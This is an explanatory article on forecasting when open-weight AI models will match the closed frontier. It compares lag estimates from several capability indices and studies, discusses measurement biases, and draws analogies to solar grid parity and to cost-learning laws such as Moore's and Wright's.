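# How Reliable Are Forecasts of When Open-Weight Models Will Match the Frontier?

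## What a crossover forecast claims

A crossover forecast gives a date at which a trailing technology will match a leading one. Energy analysts have long forecast the year in which solar power would cost no more than electricity from the grid. People who follow artificial intelligence now forecast when open-weight models will match the leading closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it acquires in training, anyone can download and run. In *Prediction*, a blog post for the company Doubleword, Dborin forecast that a frontier open-source model would come out on 3 December 2026. Such a forecast can be tested only if the forecaster has said what would count as a match and on which scale.

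### Models, indices and the frontier

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results, counts a model as open-weight rather than closed if users can download its weights. They can then host the model on their own machines and adapt it with further training. Licences for open-weight models vary, and the research institute Epoch AI lists some models as unrestricted and others as limited in use.

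Analysts compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each benchmark covers one kind of skill and stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it, so analysts combine many benchmarks into a capability index, a single number for each model. A widely quoted example is the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine benchmarks, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each supply a quarter of the score. One benchmark gives models multi-week business projects with thousands of source files. Another requires changes to open-source software and gives zero to any change that fails a blocking check. Nearly all of the index is text in English.

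The same company also publishes a Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses to compare open-weight and closed models over time. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. This method can put models evaluated on different tests on one scale.

The frontier is the best score that any publicly available model has reached by a given date, so it rises only when a new model takes the lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the frontier on the Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337. The lag is the time between the first closed model reaching a level and the first open-weight model reaching it. Raschka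 notes that developers may well have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the public frontier is a late indicator of what the leading companies can do.

Buyers want a crossover date because a lot of money can depend on it. The newsletter Interconnects notes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, but that the cost of a given task falls steeply once a permissively licensed open model can do it. A firm that expects that fall within six months has a reason not to sign a long contract for a closed model. Investors in closed developers have the opposite exposure, since they are betting that customers will keep paying extra for a lead. Tunguz, a venture investor, compared open and closed models to sailboats that raced side by side for nearly a year, until GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 brought a step change in 2026.

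People who plan for dangerous capabilities have a further reason to care about the lag, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed some sensitive requests to an older model, which Artificial Analysis (2026) saw happen in about 8% of its test tasks. A week later the model was unavailable. Developers can't reroute requests or withdraw access once others have copied the weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. For defenders, the lag is the time they have to prepare after seeing a capability in a closed model and before anyone can run a model that has it.

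### Four events that headlines run together

Buyers, investors and security planners are waiting for different things. A security planner cares about when an open-weight model reaches a fixed level of capability, regardless of where the frontier is by then. An investor cares more about whether open-weight models overtake the frontier and whether customers switch to them, while a buyer mostly wants equal quality at a lower price. Headline writers tend to combine these. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* joins a lag in capability to the news that the models are "drastically cheaper to use", although neither implies the other.

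Matching a fixed level means that an open-weight model reaches the score of one named closed model. Overtaking the frontier means that an open-weight model scores at least as high as every closed model on the same day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the closed frontier stands at 150 points, the best open-weight model stands at 142, and both gain 2 points a month. After *t* months, the closed score is C(t) = 150 + 2t and the open score is O(t) = 142 + 2t. Since O(t) = C(t − 4), open-weight models trail the frontier by four months. They match the fixed level of 150 after four months, but they never overtake the frontier if these rates continue.

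| Month | Closed frontier | Best open-weight model | Gap | Closed level just matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 142 | 8 | that of month −4 |
| 4 | 158 | 150 | 8 | that of month 0 |
| 8 | 166 | 158 | 8 | that of month 4 |
| 12 | 174 | 166 | 8 | that of month 8 |

In months 4, 8 and 12, open-weight developers match the frontier of months 0, 4 and 8 respectively, and each time a journalist can truthfully report that they have caught up with a model that recently led the world. Matching or overtaking the current frontier would require 142 + 2*t* ≥ 150 + 2*t*, which is false for every *t*. The lag and gap here are close to those Epoch AI measured for the first five months of 2026, which were about four months and 8 points.

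The real frontier advances in steps, which gives open-weight models one way to take the lead. If closed developers released nothing better for more than four months while open-weight models kept gaining 2 points a month, the curves would cross, and an open-weight model would lead until the next closed release. So far no lull has been long enough. The forecasting company FutureSearch wrote in mid-2026 that no open-weight model had ever held outright first place on a broad composite index, though some had led narrow benchmarks or tied briefly.

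On the Epoch Capabilities Index, open-weight models have kept passing old leaders while falling further behind the current one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.41, above the 150.00 of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of the previous August. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro already had 157.91, 6.5 points more than Kimi K2.6. By mid-June the open-weight GLM-5.2 had raised the best open score to 152.72, while the best closed score had risen to 161.29, widening the gap to 8.6 points.

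Even the time taken to match a fixed level is easy to misreport. The headline of EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it at 93 days, a number taken from a post by Raschka. Raschka counts 64 days from the release of Claude Fable 5.1 to the day Kimi's weights became public with a matching score. The 93 days run to 3 December, the date of Raschka's assessment, and so include the 29 days after Kimi's weights became public.

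To offer the same capability at a lower price, an open-weight model must both match a closed model's performance and cost less, and many cheap models only cost less. In June 2026 the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task on the Intelligence Index, against $0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $1.78 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It scored 44, however, while the closed models scored 55 and 56. The saving is very large for work that a 44-point model does well, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did not match the closed models' capability. A month later, Moonshot's larger Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). That was about half the price of Claude Opus 4.8 but only a tenth below GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, so whether Kimi K3 was much cheaper depended on which closed model it was compared with.

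Wide use can lag behind all of this. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats adoption separately, as open models' share of the API market, and expects that share to grow for repetitive, automated tasks. It describes the long-run course as "more of an economics question rather than an ability one". A forecast of when scores will be equal therefore leaves open when customers will switch.

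### The lesson of grid parity

Solar power had the same trouble with one word. Grid parity names the point at which solar electricity costs no more than electricity from the grid, and *A review of grid parity assessment for solar photovoltaics* describes it as the supposed tipping point of solar's competitiveness. The calculation begins with levelised cost. The US Energy Information Administration, which Power Magazine quotes, defines this as the cost per megawatt-hour, in discounted real dollars, of building and running a plant over an assumed life and pattern of use. In other words, the analyst adds up all costs over the plant's life and divides them by all the electricity it will produce, counting both future costs and future output for less the further off they are:

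levelised cost = Σ [costs in year *t* ÷ (1 + *r*)^t] ÷ Σ [output in year *t* ÷ (1 + *r*)^t]

Here *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return that the owner could earn elsewhere. A hypothetical rooftop system costs $10,000, produces 7,000 kilowatt-hours a year for 25 years and needs no upkeep. Its electricity costs about 5.7 cents per kilowatt-hour at a discount rate of zero, 10.1 cents at 5% and 15.7 cents at 10%. Subsidies also change the result. For example, the World Economic Forum's (2016) parity estimate used installed costs after the federal tax credit and any local rebates.

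A crossover forecast also depends on which price solar has to beat. A household compares the cost of power from its panels with the retail price on its bill, which includes transmission and taxes as well as generation. World Resources Institute's *Behind the Meter Solar PV* recommends this comparison, over the life of the project, for electricity that the customer produces and uses on site. A company that sells solar power to the grid receives the much lower wholesale price. In TU Delft's *Grid vs Socket parity* (2017), solar reaches socket parity when its cost equals the retail price, and grid parity when its cost equals the wholesale price.

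If the retail price is 16 cents per kilowatt-hour and the wholesale price is 5, the rooftop system at 10.1 cents has easily reached socket parity, but it costs about twice the wholesale price and so has not reached wholesale parity. Wikipedia's article *Grid parity* gives the example of Nagano in Japan, where solar had reached parity at retail prices but perhaps not at wholesale prices for the same system. The rules for selling surplus power can also determine whether a given system makes money. Suppose the household uses 40% of its output and exports 60%. If the utility pays the retail rate for exports (net metering), every kilowatt-hour is worth 16 cents and the system makes money. If the utility pays the wholesale rate, as the World Economic Forum notes some do, the average value falls to 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 5 = 9.4 cents, and the system loses money.

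Solar can also be compared with fossil plants, but the result depends on whether the plant is new or already built. An investor deciding what to build would compare solar's levelised cost with that of a new gas or coal plant, including fuel and construction. The owner of an old plant has already paid for construction and will keep running it as long as the market price covers the fuel. Because the wholesale price often reflects the fuel costs of conventional plants, the World Resources Institute advises comparing the cost of producing one more unit in a given block of time for the short run, and the average cost over the plant's life for the long run. The choice of comparison had commercial consequences, and the parties fought over it. RenewEconomy's *Is solar cheaper than grid electricity?* complains that utilities like to compare solar with the price of power from plants "paid off years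 ago", and objects that solar in most of the United States competes with the most expensive power of the day, at times of peak use.

That complaint touches on a deeper objection that economists had raised to the whole method. Joskow (2010), in *Comparing the Costs of Intermittent and Dispatchable Electricity Generating Technologies*, calls the comparison of levelised costs "seriously flawed" because it treats every megawatt-hour as the same product selling at one price. Electricity is worth more on a hot afternoon than at three in the morning, so two plants with a levelised cost of 5 cents are not equally valuable if one produces mainly when power sells for 8 cents and the other mainly when it sells for 3. According to the published version (Joskow 2011), the method overvalues wind and solar against plants that can run around the clock, and probably overvalues wind against solar. Toulouse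 School of Economics' *In search of a level playing field for electricity costs* reserves levelised cost for comparing technologies that produce at the same times, such as rival types of solar panel.

Correcting for this objection can shift a parity date without eliminating it. In *Intermittent versus Dispatchable Power Sources*, Glenk and Reichelstein (2021) compared revenue with cost in the wholesale markets of California and Texas, using a measure they named the levelised profit margin. Solar and wind both improved substantially on this measure between 2012 and 2019, mainly because their costs fell. In California, that gain far outweighed "cannibalization", the tendency of solar plants to lower prices in the hours when they all produce.

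Index points treat unlike things as interchangeable, the same weakness Joskow found in the megawatt-hour. Kimi K3 scored +18 on Artificial Analysis's test of knowledge and reliability, up from +6 for its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, because it answered 46% of the questions correctly, up from 33%. But its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have held back, rose from 39% to 51%. A legal department might reasonably prefer K2.6 despite its lower score. Equal index scores are good evidence of equal value for buyers whose work resembles the mix of tasks in the index, and weaker evidence for everyone else.

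### What a forecaster has to fix in advance

A forecast can be checked only if it names an index and its version, because a model's score can change between versions. When Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, it scored 64.9 on the Intelligence Index, about 5 points above GPT-5.5. One week later, Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.1, which replaced a benchmark that had become too easy with harder ones, and the same model scored 60. A forecast that an open-weight model would "reach 60" therefore meant roughly matching GPT-5.5 before the change and matching Claude Fable 5 after it. VentureBeat reported that top models had earlier fallen from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 replaced version 3. In August, scores rose slightly because Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade the answers. Version 4.2 followed in September and version 5 by November. Because scores change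 in these ways, Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model scores, records the date of each data pull.

A scale built for comparisons over time reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI refits its index whenever it adds benchmarks and models. In its table from late May 2026, GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 and GPT-5 scored 150.00. A few weeks later, GLM-5.1 scored 150.67 and GPT-5 still scored 150.00. Neither model had changed, and the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty around either score, but a forecast that used GPT-5's score as its threshold would have gone from false to true.

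So the threshold needs a margin as well as a number. Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as having caught up when the older closed model is no longer significantly better. By that rule, the average lag in early 2026 was four months, but it was six months if the open-weight model had to score higher outright. A threshold that moves with the frontier also needs a rule for which models count as the frontier. On 16 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index with 60 points but nobody could use it, and the best model on sale was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56. A forecaster who had written only "the frontier" would have had to choose between them after the fact.

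The lag can also depend on which release date is used. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users of its own service on 23 October 2026. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that day that the weights were not yet public and that the company promised them by 4 November. Moonshot released them on 4 November, so the model had an open-weight score for twelve days before its weights were public. Raschka counts from the day the weights became public, which gives the lag of 64 days. Counting from the first day of service would give 52.

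Last, the forecaster has to choose a time window. Holding first place for an afternoon, holding it on 31 December and holding it for most of a year are separate claims, and their probabilities can differ severalfold because the leader changes often. Epoch AI counted 17 new leaders on its index between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

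### FutureSearch's 13%

FutureSearch's forecast question defines some of these terms and leaves others open. FutureSearch asked whether an open-weight language model will be the single top-ranked model on a major aggregate leaderboard for at least 25% of the days of 2027, or about 91 days. A tie counts as half a day, so 60 days in shared first place would count as 30. The analysis mainly uses the Intelligence Index, with a cross-check on LMArena, which rates models by having people vote between two models' answers.

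Open-weight models were behind in mid-2026. Claude Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index with 60 points, GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 59, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had 51. On LMArena, the best model that was clearly open-weight ranked about 27th. But several Chinese developers were releasing strong open-weight models in quick succession, and one of these might take first place if closed releases paused. FutureSearch estimated a roughly 35 to 45% chance that an open-weight model would reach first place at any point during 2027, and gave 13% as its final answer to the whole question.

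If 13% is the chance of reaching first place multiplied by the chance of then holding it for 91 days, the second chance must be between 29% (0.13 ÷ 0.45) and 37% (0.13 ÷ 0.35). Past leaders provide a rough check on that range, though the data come from Epoch AI's index and not the one FutureSearch mainly used. Of the 17 models that have led Epoch AI's index since GPT-4, two stayed first for at least 91 days: OpenAI's o1-mini, for 96 days from September 2024, and its o1, for 98 days from December 2024. Among models that took the lead after o1, GPT-5 held it longest, at 61 days.

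Given that record, a one-in-three chance that a single open-weight model would stay in first place for 91 days looks high. The figure makes more sense if the days can be added up across several open-weight models over the year, or if one model can lose first place and regain it. FutureSearch's wording, "an open-weight LLM", allows either the strict or the looser reading, and the two would deserve different probabilities. The question also refers only to "a major aggregate AI benchmark leaderboard", without naming an index or version, so people could disagree about whether a model that led LMArena but not the Intelligence Index counted.

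Evidence from the months after the forecast is mixed. On 23 October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon and only 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By 4 December, after further closed releases, EconoTimes put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. The October score makes a brief turn in first place during 2027 look a little more plausible, but a three-month stay looks no more likely than before. On the Progress Index, the publication of Kimi's weights on 4 November took open-weight models past Claude Fable 5 in under five months, but not into first place. Claude Fable 5 had led the Intelligence Index when FutureSearch wrote its forecast.

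## Measuring how far behind open-weight models have been

The time open-weight models took to pass Claude Fable 5 is one measurement of the lag. Forecasters want many, because most assume that the next lag will resemble past ones. Researchers' published figures for 2026 range from about two months to about ten.

### Timing one level at a time

The simplest method is to pick a level of performance and count the months between the release of the first closed model to reach it and the release of the first open-weight model to do so. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study on the forum LessWrong, applies this method to 17 benchmarks. It uses many score levels on each benchmark, usually one every five percentage points from 5% upwards, and treats each gap as one data point.

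OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024, and it was the first model to pass certain levels on several benchmarks. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of the same kind, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, and it passed several of those levels too. Each benchmark where o1-preview was the first model to pass a level and R1 was the first open-weight model to pass it gives a data point of about 4.3 months. If this happened at several levels on one benchmark, the researchers count only one of them.

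Few benchmarks have tested every important model, and a missing one can distort the measured lag. If the first open-weight model able to reach a level was never tested, the lag is counted until another open-weight model reaches it. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge, for each level, whether the two recorded models could plausibly have been the first to reach it, and they dropped levels where an untested model would probably have changed the lag a lot. They overruled some of its decisions, each time to keep a data point it had rejected. About 110 data points remained.

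Luck also affects which model reaches a level first. Suppose a level is set at 60%, several models would average 58% over many runs, and a single test has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each model then has about a 16% chance of passing the level by luck. If the benchmark's owners test five of these models from the closed side, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. If they test one open-weight model, it is 16%. The recorded date for closed models will therefore often be too early, making the measured lag too long. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It favours whichever side has more models in the test, usually the closed side, and the researchers did not correct for it.

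### Forward-looking and backward-looking lags

The 4.3-month lag between o1-preview (September 2024) and R1 (January 2025) can be dated to either release. A forward-looking lag is dated to the closed release and measures how long open-weight developers took to reach what was then the frontier. A backward-looking lag is dated to the open-weight release and measures how old the performance it matched was. Forecasters usually want the forward-looking lag for today's frontier, but nobody can know it until open-weight models reach that frontier.

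Analysts who estimate the lag from recent data tend to underestimate it, because they can only average the lags for levels that open-weight models have already matched. Suppose closed models pass one new level in coding and one in reasoning every month, and open-weight models need three months to match a coding level and nine to match a reasoning level. The true average lag is six months. An analyst who looks at the levels that closed models passed in the past eight months will find some matched coding levels and no matched reasoning levels, and will report an average of three months.

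The lag in matching o1 is a real example. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier LessWrong post, gives results on WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. Open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4 on it, and eleven months after o1-preview came out, they still had not matched o1. An average of completed lags at that point would have left out the lag behind o1.

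Backward-looking lags avoid this bias because each can be fully measured on the date assigned to it, which is why *How far behind are open models?* uses them. However, they react late. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of its largest jumps in cyberattack skill from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that July that the lag was narrowing, but warned that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

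A strong release can also match several old levels at once. One reader of the LessWrong study asked how Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, could have a ten-month lag on the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. One of the researchers replied that the model itself was less than ten months behind, but that it had passed a level that had gone unmatched for about ten months. Raschka looks up only the model's own score, which is the highest level it reached and usually the most recent one, so his method tends to give a shorter lag for the same model.

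### How the lag grows between releases

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. It grows by a day every day until an open-weight developer releases something better, which is how Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 64 days to 93. If a new open-weight leader came out every 60 days, and each was 64 days behind on release, the lag would average 64 days across releases but 64 + 60 ÷ 2 = 94 days across the calendar.

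In October 2025, Epoch AI compared when the best closed and the best open-weight models reached the same scores on its index, leaving out scores that no open-weight model had reached. Since January 2023, open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The headline gave the average as three months. The lag varied widely within the period. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

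In May 2026 Epoch AI averaged over days instead. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its analysts took the best open-weight model so far and looked for the latest date on which it would still have been level with the closed frontier. They refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the refits. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright.

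The 5% rule is lenient towards models with few results, because their scores vary more between refits. Epoch AI described the four-month lag as slightly larger than October's, but the two averages differ by half a month and come from different methods, so they are weak evidence that the lag grew.

Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in cybersecurity depends heavily on the date of measurement. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in mid-October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cyber version of the index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), though some of the scores rest on only a few tests. But GLM-5.3 had been out since at least 21 August, when Cloutier, Kan and colleagues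 (2026) discussed it as an open model in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. If closed models first reached 160 points in April, GLM-5.3 was less than five months behind when it was released.

All these lags are measured from the closed model's release. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, so measuring from the end of training would add about seven months to any lag behind GPT-4.

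### The published figures

Two government bodies have run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro soon after its release in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. AISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step simulation that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has few of them.

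Cloutier and colleagues object to using the same benchmarks for all years, because developers eventually saturate them. They chose new benchmarks for each era of AI and measured how long open-weight developers took to match that era's leading closed models. On the benchmarks for the current era of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

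| Date | Source | Index or tests | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average over matched scores since January 2023 | 3.5 months (headline: 3) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | 16 benchmarks in five fields, some non-public | Age of the closed model that DeepSeek V4 Pro resembles | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average over days, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
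| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | Threshold method, backward-looking | 4–6 months |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | Threshold method, backward-looking | 8–10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity tasks and simulated attacks | Time between releases of comparable models | 4–7 months |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Benchmarks for AI agents | Time to pass two named closed models | 4.8 and 6 months |
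| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Questions about photos of IKEA furniture assembly | Open-weight against closed models | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber version of Epoch's index | Age of matched level in mid-October | 6–7 months |
| November 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index | Age of matched score when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out | 64 days |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index | Age of matched score on that day | 93 days |

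### Why the figures disagree

Estimates of the lag vary widely even for a single closed model, o1-preview. On the levels that DeepSeek R1 passed, open-weight models caught up in 4.3 months, the same interval as Raschka's 130 days for R1. On the composite score that Cloutier and colleagues built from reasoning benchmarks, R1 fell 12.1 points short of o1-preview, and an updated R1 closed the gap only in May 2025, after 8.5 months. On WeirdML, no open-weight model had caught up after eleven months. The release dates are the same in every case, so the differences come entirely from the benchmarks.

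**Contamination and training to the test.** Contamination means that benchmark questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. A developer can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark. Both raise public benchmark scores more than general ability. Both are harder to do with private benchmarks, because their owners keep the questions secret. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag on private benchmarks is almost twice the lag on public ones, and the researchers suspect open-weight developers of some mixture of the two. They expect the lag on real work to be longer still, because closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

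CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, found the same pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model scored 96 or 97% on three public mathematics contests, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 92 to 95%. It was far behind on the two tests that CAISI classed as held out and uncontaminated, scoring 46% against 63% on ARC-AGI-2 and 44% against 60% on PortBench, where models have to rewrite software tools in another programming language. In DeepSeek's own published results, the model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

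To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, the method behind the Progress Index. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescaled abilities so that every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

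These comparisons can't fully separate the effect of a benchmark being private from the effect of what it tests. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are private, but they also test different skills from a mathematics contest, and open-weight models may be weaker at those skills. The LessWrong researchers had the same difficulty. Reasoning benchmarks had the longest lags in their data, but all three were private.

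**Degraded hosting.** People who run private benchmarks often avoid a developer's own service so that the developer never sees the questions. Instead, they use outside companies that host open-weight models and promise to keep no data. Bugs at these hosts can make a model slightly worse in ways that are hard to detect, which would lengthen the measured lag, especially on private benchmarks. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself on cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked for errors by reproducing the company's published score on a graduate-level science test. It still measured a lag of eight months, so bad hosting can't be the main explanation for that model's lag.

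A fair test also needs prompts and tools that suit the model. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

Closed models may have had an advantage on two of the private benchmarks in the LessWrong study. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, has to send its questions to the closed developers' services during testing. If either exposure raised closed models' scores, the study started measuring the lag too early. The estimate of eight to ten months for private tests may therefore be too long, while four to six months is probably too short for work that developers haven't practised on.

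**Self-reported scores.** Developers can pick the settings and number of attempts that suit their own models. Claude Opus 4.7 audited the sources of the study's scores, and the researchers lightly edited its account. Claude rated six of the 17 benchmarks as clean, meaning one independent party had run every model the same way. Four relied largely on scores that developers reported or outsiders submitted, and the other seven had milder problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, every level that an open-weight model was first to pass depended on a number from public or self-reported sources. The data from 2023 and 2024 has more of these scores, so the early part of any long trend is the least reliable.

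**Index revisions.** Between October 2025 and May 2026, Epoch AI raised its score for Moonshot's Kimi K2 from 134.84 to 140.60. GPT-5's main score was 150.00 both times, so Kimi K2 went from 15 points behind it to 9, although neither model had changed. Part of the reason is that Epoch AI had begun to give each model a single score across all settings, whereas in October it had scored GPT-5 separately at medium and high effort. For comparison, Epoch AI reported an average gap of 7 points in October.

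An index can also leave out an important model. Epoch AI scores only models with enough public results, and its May data had no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had been released a month earlier. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The four-month and eight-month lags published that May are therefore based on different open-weight models as well as different tests. Epoch AI had warned of a similar omission in October 2025, when it thought the gap probably looked larger than it was because newer open-weight models lacked scores.

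**Different skills.** Developers choose what to train for, so open-weight models may trail by different amounts in different fields. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. That could lengthen the cyber lag without affecting the general one, but the effect seems to have been small. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks and concludes that the lag has broadly held. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June 2026 and Kimi's weights from November, a lag of about five months.

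### What a forecast built on one index leaves out

Epoch AI's interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months covers the uncertainty within one index but not the choice of index, which matters more. In May 2026 a forecaster could have started from a lag of four months, six months under Epoch AI's stricter rule, or eight months using CAISI's tests. That choice alone moves the projected date by up to four months, before any assumptions about the future.

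By August, for example, Kimi K3 had passed Claude Fable 5 on the composite score of Cloutier and colleagues, but no open-weight model passed it on the Progress Index until Kimi K3.1 Pro did on 4 November. A forecast that an open-weight model would match Claude Fable 5 by the end of September was therefore right on the composite score and wrong on the Progress Index. Cloutier and colleagues say they still preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it and largely because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real tasks.

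The sources also disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking, which matters for forecasts that extrapolate it. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks. AISI found that the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era, but this conclusion relies on three eras and on the choice of closed model that begins each one. The time fell from 8.5 months in the reasoning era to 4.8 months, close to half, if the agent era begins with Claude Opus 4.5, but only to 6 months if it begins with GPT-5.2, which scored higher on the team's own tests.

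The trend in Raschka's lags on release depends on which models one picks. The lag fell from 130 days for DeepSeek R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026. Ergo never led the open-weight field, so its lag is weak evidence of how far behind the best open-weight model was, but it matters to a buyer who can't use a Chinese model.

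Forecasters can reduce errors by choosing a test that matches how the forecast will be used. A security planner should use the cyber lag and plan for the short end of the range, because preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. A firm buying a model for its own unpublished work has more reason to start from the private-benchmark figure of eight to ten months, even though some of its biases make it too long. Anyone relying on a single public index should expect the lag on unfamiliar tasks to be up to about twice as long.

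## Extrapolating a price trend and its margin of error

A forecaster who uses past lags to predict a future date must assume that some pattern in the data will continue. Researchers have tested this kind of assumption most thoroughly on prices, because long price records exist for products as different as transistors, polyethylene and beer. They have worked out how to extend a trend and how far off the forecast usually is.

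### Two laws of falling cost

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalised Moore's law is the claim that the cost of a technology falls by a steady percentage each year:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

Here p(t) is the cost after *t* years and μ, the drift, is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured a drift of −0.10 for solar modules, a fall of about 10% a year, and −0.50 for transistors, a fall of 39% a year.

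Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aeroplane production, and the curve it describes is called the experience curve. It ties cost to the total number of units ever made, Z:

p = p(1) × Z^ω

Each doubling of cumulative production, Z, multiplies the cost by 2^ω. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated ω at −0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling cut the price by about 23%.

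Wright's law predicts price from cumulative production, so it can't give a date without a forecast of production. Cumulative production of solar modules had been growing by about 37% a year. If that continued for ten years, it would rise 24-fold and the price would fall by 70%. If the growth rate (in logarithms) were half as large, the price would fall by only 45% in ten years and would take twenty years to fall by 70%. The analyst also has to decide whose production counts. *The structure of technological learning* shows, for machines that make hydrogen from water, that projections can differ materially at the same learning rate, depending on how much variants and regions learn from each other.

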